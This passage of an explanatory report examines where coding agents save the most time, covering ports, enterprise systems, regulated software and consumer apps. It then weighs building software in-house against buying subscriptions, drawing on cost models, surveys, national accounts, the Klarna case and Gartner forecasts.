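Agents probably save time in existing codebases, though less than in new projects. The gap may come from the missing tests, unwritten rules and cautious reviewers common with old code, rather than from its age. Agents may save more time on a small repair to an old program with good tests than on a complicated feature in a new one. For most changes, the main work left is understanding how they affect the rest of the program and getting someone to approve them.

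### Ports, migrations and rewrites

A port rewrites a program in another language or for another system while keeping its behavior. Agents are well suited to porting because the old program serves as the specification. The agent can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference. Most of the ten problems the agent solved alone in CLAX-PT were of this type, and one involved matching exact coefficients from a 14,000-line C program.

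Comparing outputs doesn't show which of the old program's behaviors are worth keeping. If an old payroll program has always rounded half cents down, an exact copy will do the same, and someone has to decide whether that is a rule or a mistake. Differences may also go unnoticed on inputs that nobody tried, as happened with the 0.27 in CLAX-PT.

Many old business programs use COBOL, a language from 1959. In the Stanford data, AI raised productivity by at most 5 percent on work in COBOL and other less common languages, and sometimes lowered it. Translating COBOL programs into a popular language may go better, because the agent mostly has to read COBOL and can write the popular language, but the data don't cover this.

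A migration also moves records and their users to the new system. If the firm replaces an old equipment database, an agent can quickly write a program that copies the loans. Someone still has to decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same borrower, and staff need to keep lending cameras during the change. In *EvoCode-Bench*, agents generally scored lower on tasks that adapted existing programs than on tasks that built new ones, but the tasks also differed in other ways that may explain the lower scores. Most of the remaining cost of a migration comes from deciding what to keep and making the move safely. A pure port with good tests can gain almost as much as a new project.

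### Enterprise software with many parts

Large business systems may include customer accounts, orders, billing, permissions and reports, with several programs that have to run together. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build 30 such systems from scratch. The researchers wrote specifications averaging 4,363 lines, each based on a working open-source product. They also gave the agents answers to ambiguous points and a prepared computer with the necessary databases. To make sure the tests were fair, they checked that each original product passed them.

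Even with such exact specifications, the best result was 20.7 percent, from Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. Results were generally worst for collaboration tools and for commerce and finance. Every pairing of a model and an agent program except the leading one scored below 7 percent on commerce and finance, where an order, its payment and the accounts all have to agree.

Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the systems to see what had gone wrong. In 63.5 percent of them, the system never ran stably. Another 32.1 percent could be opened but were structurally incomplete. Missing business rules were the main problem in only 3.8 percent, because few attempts worked well enough for the rules to matter.

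Taking more steps didn't by itself raise scores. GPT-5.4 took an average of 36 steps and stopped after about seven minutes, before testing the system thoroughly. MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps but scored slightly lower, since many of its repairs failed.

The scoring partly explains why the numbers are so low. If a login fails, the benchmark skips the tests that depend on it, so the agent gets no credit for correct code behind the login. A developer might fix the login in an hour, making much of the remaining system usable. The agents also worked without human help, and few firms would build a billing system that way.

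The models tested date from the spring of 2026, and scores on small web applications have risen a great deal since then. Current models would probably do much better on SaaSBench too, so 20.7 percent is a poor measure of what they can build. The more lasting result is that setting up many parts and making them work together was still difficult with an exact specification. A real company system must also exchange data with other departments and suppliers, and an agent can't grant itself access to their systems. Integration therefore remains the main cost of enterprise software, even when the individual screens are cheap to build.

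### Regulated and safety-critical software

Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates drug doses for an infusion pump. Coding takes 11 days, the same as for the equipment register, but the safety analysis, independent tests and documents for the regulator take another 60. (These figures are invented.) If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the hospital saves 9.9 of 71 days, or about 14 percent. The firm with the register saves the same number of days, but that is nearly half of its project. The saving is therefore much less likely to change the decision whether to build the pump program.

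Besides writing code, agents could help by drafting documents and writing tests for each requirement. The saving would be larger if regulators accepted such work after a person had checked it. However, mistakes are so serious that buyers will still want people to inspect the parts that could hurt someone.

There is little direct evidence on how much regulated and mission-critical software gains. Malo and colleagues cite Klotz's argument that such systems are harder to replace with custom-built software, but that argument rests on reasoning about costs. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one developer directing several agents on an existing company system subject to regulation. It notes that almost no studies examine such settings, because most experiments use small, self-contained or open-source tasks. A few successful cases would not show that agents are safe in such systems,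 because the failures that matter most are rare.

### Consumer products that need an audience

A developer who wants to track a daily running habit can have an agent build an app in an evening. The developer knows what the app should do and will use it the next morning. Publishing it on the App Store may require no change to the code, but strangers then have to find the app, prefer it to hundreds of similar ones and keep using it.

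Agents have made it cheaper to enter the consumer app market but no easier to succeed there. Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps but no rise in their total use. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers attributed the gap between coding gains and finished results to human processes that hadn't changed. For consumer products, those include learning what people want and getting their attention.

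The Craft suite has an advantage in finding users because it offers free versions of products that people already know and pay for. Its release files have more than 4.1 million downloads, although that count includes automatic updates and doesn't show how many people use the programs. The developer of a new kind of app has to explain why anyone would want it, and finding users can easily cost more than the agent saved.

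### The categories compared

The table lists the categories roughly from largest to smallest expected saving, as a share of total cost. The top and bottom of the order are fairly clear, but the middle is less certain because nobody has measured the categories with the same method. A project's saving may also differ from its category's, for example if a scientist needs only a simple script.

| Category | Main remaining cost | Evidence | Strength |
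|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts and internal tools | Describing the task, and upkeep of tools that stay in use | Engineers' answers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code*; Stack Overflow survey of 13,338 in-house builders | Moderate that people do more of this work; weak on how much they save |
| Prototypes and small web applications | Security and finishing, if the application stays online | Vibe Code Bench; Deng and colleagues on security flaws | Strong that agents can build them; weak on total cost |
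| Ports, migrations and rewrites | Choosing which behavior to keep, and moving data and users | Agent-built C compiler; CLAX-PT; *EvoCode-Bench* | Weak: two cases and a small benchmark |
| Changes to large existing codebases | Understanding side effects, and review | Denisov-Blanch; METR; Mazloomzadeh and colleagues; the company that doubled its pull requests | Moderate that the gain is smaller than in new projects; weak on its size with current agents |
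| Scientific software | Expert judgment of whether results make sense | Nguyen; *FrontierPhysics* | Weak on savings; good examples of how tests can mislead |
| Multi-system enterprise software | Setup and integration | Ren and colleagues | Strong for models from spring 2026; weak for current ones |
| Consumer products | Learning what users want and getting their attention | Demirer and colleagues | Moderate: good data on new apps, rough measures of their use |
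| Regulated and safety-critical software | Verification, documents and legal responsibility | Klotz's cost argument; *One Developer Is All You Need* | Very weak: mostly reasoning |

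## When building replaces buying

The equipment register would have replaced a spreadsheet. Many other programs would replace something the firm already pays for, usually software as a service (SaaS), which a vendor runs on its own computers and rents out at a monthly price per user, or seat. For these programs, building also has to cost less than the subscription.

### Make or buy

Economists call this the make-or-buy decision. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could hire one another job by job. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. A firm does a job itself when that costs less than the purchase price plus these extra costs. Oliver Williamson added in 1975 that a buyer's position can weaken over time. A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from at first,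 but once its staff and records depend on one of them, that supplier can ask for a higher price at renewal.

Software buyers also share the development cost, so cheaper coding saves them much less than it saves firms that build their own. In the earlier example, a vendor spent $300,000 on a loan register, and each of its 1,000 customers paid $300 of that. If agents cut the vendor's spending by 90 percent, each customer's share falls by $270. A firm that builds its own register has nobody to share its coding costs with, so the same percentage cut saves it $9,900.

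### What each choice costs

Malo and colleagues write the comparison as two sums. Each covers one customer and one workflow over a fixed number of months.

cost of buying = price + integration + administration + lock-in

cost of building = implementation + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failure

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Price | The subscription for every month of the period |
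| Integration | Connecting the product to the firm's other systems |
| Administration | Managing accounts, permissions and the contract |
| Lock-in | The cost of depending on the vendor, such as a price rise the firm cannot escape |
| Implementation | Writing the program, or adapting an open-source one, including model charges |
| Checking | Finding out whether it does what the firm needs, including model charges for tests |
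| Migration | Moving records and users to the new program |
| Hosting | The computer it runs on, and model charges if the program itself uses AI |
| Maintenance | Repairs, updates and changes |
| Expected failure | The chance of a failure times the loss it would cause |

The cost comparison is between workflows because few customers use all of a product's features. A company may use its image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files, so a small tool that does those three things could replace the editor.

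Malo and colleagues also include a figure for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, which can favor either building or buying. Their "software substitution frontier" is the set of workflows for which building is still cheaper. If agents lower the total cost of building, the frontier expands to include more workflows, probably starting with narrow jobs such as recording a screen or merging PDF files. They have not yet calculated this comparison for a real customer.

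### Forty seats at $15 a month

Suppose 40 employees at a firm use a rented project board to record tasks, owners and due dates. The firm pays $15 per seat and expects to use the board for three years. The table compares that subscription with three versions of building a replacement. All the figures are invented, and they leave out the buyer's integration, administration and lock-in costs.

| Cost over 36 months | Buy | Build with an agent | Build at the old coding cost | Build with an agent, double upkeep |
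|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $21,600 | | | |
| Implementation and checking | | $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Migration | | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Upkeep | | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Hosting | | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Expected failure | | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $21,600 | $17,800 | $42,800 | $26,800 |

When implementation and checking cost $30,000, building cost about twice as much as the subscription. The agent cuts that item to $5,000, which makes building $3,800 cheaper than the subscription. This assumes that upkeep takes a quarter of a developer-day, or two hours, a month. At half a day a month, buying would be cheaper even if coding and checking were free, because the other costs come to $21,800, which is $200 more than the subscription.

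The firm breaks even if upkeep takes a little under three hours a month, but upkeep is hard to predict for a program that nobody has written yet. It makes up about half of the $17,800, less than the 60 percent usually found in maintenance studies, so two hours a month may be optimistic. But if the ignored costs of buying came to more than $5,200, building would still be cheaper even with half a day of upkeep a month.

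Larger teams also have more reason to build, other things being equal, because the subscription cost rises with every seat and most of the cost of building does not. With an agent and light upkeep, building becomes cheaper than subscribing at 33 seats. The threshold rises to 50 seats if upkeep doubles, and it was 80 at the old coding cost.

The firm also has to keep using the board long enough to recover the cost of building it. It spends $6,000 before anyone can use its own version and then saves about $270 a month, so it breaks even after 22 months. If the team abandoned the board after a year, buying would have cost $7,200 and building about $9,900.

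The vendor can also respond by cutting its price. Building costs the firm about $12.36 per seat per month, so the vendor could keep the customer by charging $12. The firm would then save $4,320 over three years without building anything. Malo and colleagues expect that vendors may face this price pressure before they lose many sales. The pressure would be difficult to see in statistics on how much software people build.

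### Purchases that organizations skipped

The most direct evidence that firms are choosing to build comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Thirty-two percent said their organization had skipped buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build its own version.

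McKinsey asked this question only of respondents whose organizations regularly use AI, nearly nine in ten of the sample. If none of the other organizations skipped a purchase for this reason, the share for the whole sample is about 28 percent.

The share was highest in technology (41 percent) and healthcare (39 percent), and lowest in insurance (19 percent) and the public sector (17 percent). Healthcare's high share is surprising for such a heavily regulated industry, but only 47 respondents worked in it. Hospitals also use software for room bookings and stock lists, which is much easier to replace than the software in an infusion pump.

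McKinsey calls 92 respondents high performers because they credit AI with at least 5 percent of their organization's operating profit and say its impact is significant. Nearly half of them reported skipping a purchase, against 31 percent of the others. They may be better at building software, or they may just be more enthusiastic about AI and describe its effects more generously. They were also about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

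An organization counts in the 32 percent even if it skipped only one add-on and renewed 60 subscriptions. The survey did not cover how much the skipped purchases would have cost, whether the replacements worked, or whether anyone still uses them. Some of the organizations might never have bought the product, and only realized afterwards that they could have built it. The result is good evidence that coding agents now affect some purchasing decisions, but not of how much money is involved.

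Other reports offer similar but less detailed evidence. In a July poll of senior US leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), many said they were developing custom software in-house, and most said they were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) describes five startups that dropped subscriptions. However, only 18.6 percent of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey who build in-house said they were replacing a paid vendor.

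Malo and colleagues also describe Archie, an internal tool that the software company Lucid built to research customer accounts after looking at commercial products. In its own description of Archie, Lucid mentions usage charges, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance, which are mostly the same terms as in the second sum.

A customer can also adopt a program that someone else has published. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and looked for open-source alternatives to them. Their broad search found 575 projects, a third of them created since coding agents began to arrive. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a narrow tool for recording a screen, were that recent. The search matched some projects by keyword, so 575 is an upper limit. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors and those from before ChatGPT had 167, which raises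 the question of who will maintain the new ones. (The older projects have also had longer to attract people.)

### Purchases that keep growing

Spending figures show little sign of a general move from buying to building. Malo and colleagues took the US national accounts and compared three kinds of business software investment:

| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
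| Custom software from outside firms | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software that firms build themselves | 14.0% | 13.3% |

If firms were replacing packaged products with their own, the first row should have fallen and the last should have risen, but the opposite happened. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that worldwide software spending would rise 15.5 percent this year to $1,468 billion, after growing 13.9 percent in 2025. Because the forecast is of money spent, its growth can come from higher prices and new AI products as well as additional customers.

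Malo and colleagues also counted installations through Homebrew, a tool many developers use to install programs on a Mac. Yearly installs of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installs of Notion, an app for notes and shared documents, rose from 6,140 to 60,782. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion, had only 2.4 percent as many installs.

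Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, did much better, reaching 54 percent of Postman's installs on Homebrew. But Bruno began before ChatGPT, and Postman's installs grew at the same time, so Bruno does not seem to have simply taken Postman's users. Installs also don't measure paid seats, and Homebrew counts only Mac users who share their data. Still, Postman's users are programmers, who should find it easier than anyone to build a replacement.

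The custom software in the middle row may be more exposed than packaged products, because outside firms write it for one customer at a time and cannot spread the cost either. Its share fell the most. The number of active buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr fell 21.9 percent in a year, and the number of clients on Upwork fell 4.1 percent. But both sites sell many services besides programming, and custom software's share may have fallen partly because packaged software grew rapidly.

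### How the national accounts can miss in-house software

Statisticians can measure spending on software subscriptions by adding up what firms pay. Software that a firm builds for itself has no sale price, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, values it by what the firm pays its developers.

Suppose five developers earn $150,000 each and spend all their time on internal programs. The accounts record $750,000 of investment, and would record the same amount if agents let those five people build three times as many programs. If the firm decides three developers are now enough, recorded investment falls to $450,000, although the firm may be building more than before. A storekeeper who spends a weekend building a register with an agent probably adds nothing to the total, since the storekeeper isn't paid as a developer.

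The falling share of in-house software is therefore weak evidence that firms are building less. The rising share of packaged software is better evidence, because the accounts do measure purchases. But the national figures end in 2025, the year coding agents arrived, while McKinsey's respondents answered in mid-2026.

The two findings can easily both be true. A firm that pays $500,000 a year for 60 products might build one tool to avoid a new $10,000 subscription while its vendors raise their prices by 5 percent. The firm would answer yes to McKinsey's question, but its spending on purchased software would rise by $25,000. Measuring substitution would require following individual customers and recording what they built, what they stopped paying for and what they bought instead. Malo and colleagues know of no such data.

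### Klarna, Salesforce and Workday

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, is a well-known example of a firm that dropped big vendors. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on a conference call that Klarna had just shut down Salesforce, which holds customer records, and would shut down Workday, which handles personnel records and payroll, within a few weeks. He credited AI, standardization and simplification, according to a quote published by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Many people took this to mean that AI had replaced both products.

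Siemiatkowski had already given a more detailed account that year in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors. Some of the work done in Salesforce had moved to Klarna's own software and some to Slack, a messaging product that Salesforce owns, so Klarna was still a large Salesforce customer. Payroll went to another vendor, Deel. Klarna brought its information about teams and reporting lines in-house because it wanted it for Kiki, an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions about the company.

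Siemiatkowski said the main reason was that each additional system gave people another place to look for information, and they stopped sharing what they knew. In March 2025 he explained the decision again in a post quoted by ITPro: "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM." Klarna had brought its data together using Neo4j, a database that stores records and the links between them. Eifrem, the head of Neo4j, gives a similar account in Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, though he benefits from the publicity. Siemiatkowski added that he did not expect other firms to do the same.

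Klarna therefore replaced two vendors with its own software, a database product, another vendor's product and a different product from one of the original vendors. It was mostly trying to avoid the cost of connecting too many systems. It made these decisions before the first widely used coding agents came out in 2025, so the case is very weak evidence about the effect of cheaper code.

Klarna has not published what it saved or what the replacements cost, and outsiders doubted that the move made sense. ITPro's *How is he doing this?* reports that Marc Benioff was puzzled, though as the head of Salesforce he had an obvious interest. The human resources analyst Josh Bersin, who had less at stake, says in *Klarna Claims AI Will Replace Workday* that many much larger companies have tried to build such systems and gone back to vendors. He also questions whether a firm should put its best engineers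 on mature products like these. His warning about upkeep is fair, but the companies he has in mind used older tools.

Siemiatkowski also argued that Klarna learned from building its own software. The company built a chatbot that interviewed employees about their work, and startups later sold similar products. He said Klarna might buy one today, but he was glad it had built its own because the staff used what they learned on other projects. The two sums have no term for that benefit, so it would have to go into the figure for things that are hard to price. The benefit probably shrinks as a firm gains experience.

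### Gartner's $234 billion

Vendors can lose revenue to AI even when no customer builds a replacement. If the firm with the 40-seat project board has one agent update tasks and answer questions about them, and only ten people still need to open the board themselves, the firm can cut its three-year subscription cost from $21,600 to $5,400. It would still be using the vendor's program, which would still hold all the data.

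In what Gartner (2026) calls agentic arbitrage, agents complete tasks across several systems and people spend less time in each one. Gartner predicted on July 1, 2026, that up to $234 billion of enterprise application spending would be exposed to it by 2030, roughly 20 percent of spending on such applications as a service that year.

The number is a forecast of how much spending is exposed, not of how much software customers will build for themselves. Gartner expects existing vendors to win back part of that spending with new products and other firms to take the rest. Its analyst George Brocklehurst called the change a metamorphosis rather than an apocalypse. The forecast also depends on how quickly firms let agents work across their systems by 2030, which nobody can know yet.

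PYMNTS reports that some vendors have started metering agents' access to their products and basing prices on outcomes, for example by charging a fee for each customer request the software resolves. Both changes protect a vendor's income when customers buy fewer seats. Metering also makes partial replacement more expensive, because a firm that builds its own screens but leaves its records with the vendor may have to pay whenever those screens read the records.

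A vendor could go further and keep its technical documentation away from agents, but that can backfire. Siemiatkowski told Workday that ChatGPT could not explain how to connect to the company's product because the instructions were behind a login, but could explain Slack's public instructions well. Malo and colleagues found no evidence that hiding documentation stops customers from copying a product, and point out that hiding it makes the product harder to learn.

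### What a vendor's code is worth

Investors disagree about how well vendors will survive this. Messer (2026) writes in *The SaaS debt trap* that vendors' multiples, the ratios of their market value to their sales or profits, have collapsed. But Dina (2026) reports in *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge* that Atlassian's quarterly revenue rose 28 percent and that its shares rose by as much as 39 percent on the news. Atlassian makes Jira and Trello, which do much the same job as the project board in the example. One good quarter is not conclusive, but customers were clearly not leaving in large numbers. In August 2026, employment at US software publishers was only about 2 percent below its 2022 peak.

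In *The great software IP writedown*, Alderson (2026) argues that software itself is losing value. (A write-down is a cut in the recorded value of something a company owns.) Alderson argues that unusually high profits normally come from a monopoly, from network effects (a product becomes more useful as more people use it) or from corruption and coercion. Most small and medium-sized software companies have none of these but still earn very high margins. Alderson attributes these margins to a shortage of people who could build software, and says agents are removing that shortage.

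A shortage of developers probably doesn't fully explain software vendors' high margins, because scarce developers should be able to demand higher pay, which would leave less profit for their employers. A simpler reason is that a vendor writes a program once and serves each additional customer at almost no cost. Coding agents do not change this, but they make it cheaper for a competitor to write a similar program and offer it for less.

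Alderson's other points do not depend on scarcity. Customers increasingly want software made for their own field, so each product will have fewer possible buyers. A vendor could build hundreds of small products, but Alderson finds that building is ten times faster while selling to businesses is as slow as ever. Anyone can copy a successful product by giving an agent some screenshots. Alderson thinks the Craft suite's Photoshop clone arguably has more features than GIMP, the free image editor volunteers have worked on for 30 years, though the Craft developers also completed features first.

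Finally, agents can now move a customer's data from one product to another, even when the vendor offers no export. This lowers the lock-in term in the first sum, so it makes buying cheaper as well. A customer who can leave easily takes less risk in signing a contract and can make vendors compete on price. Alderson's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction that prices will fall than that customers will build. Alderson does expect a market for software subscriptions to survive, with smaller products.

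One argument for buying is that a subscription pays for more than the code. In the project board example, implementation and checking make up only $5,000 of the $17,800 cost of building. The rest goes to moving the data, keeping the program running, repairing it and covering the cost of failures. A vendor does most of that for all its customers at once, and may also supply security certificates, legal compliance and someone to call when the board stops working. Malo and colleagues cite the economist David Teece, who explained in 1986 that services and distribution can keep a firm profitable even when others can easily copy its product.

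On this view, a vendor could stop selling a customer its standard application and still keep most of that customer's money. The firm would have an agent build a board that follows its own approval rules, while the vendor stored the records, controlled access, made backups and kept the logs that auditors ask for. Under double upkeep, the firm in the example loses $5,200 by building. Renting those services might cost it $6,000 over three years, replace its $1,800 of hosting and cut its own upkeep from $18,000 to $6,000. The total would then be $19,000, less than the $21,600 subscription, but the vendor's income from this customer would fall by about 72 percent.

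Both sides can therefore be right about different vendors. A tool that merges PDF files offers little besides its code, so Alderson's argument fits it well. A payroll service must follow tax rules that change every year and answers for its mistakes, so a firm would still pay for most of the service even if the code were free. Project boards are somewhere in between.

Malo and colleagues propose dates for checking whether building is replacing buying. By 2028, new surveys could show whether more than 18.6 percent of in-house builders say they are replacing a vendor. By 2031, vendors whose products are easy to rebuild should have weaker prices, fewer seats or lower revenue than other vendors. Malo and colleagues treat the near-total disappearance of paid applications by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis. If alternatives multiply but customers keep renewing, they would conclude that maintenance,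 trust and integration are worth more than one would expect from cheaper code alone.
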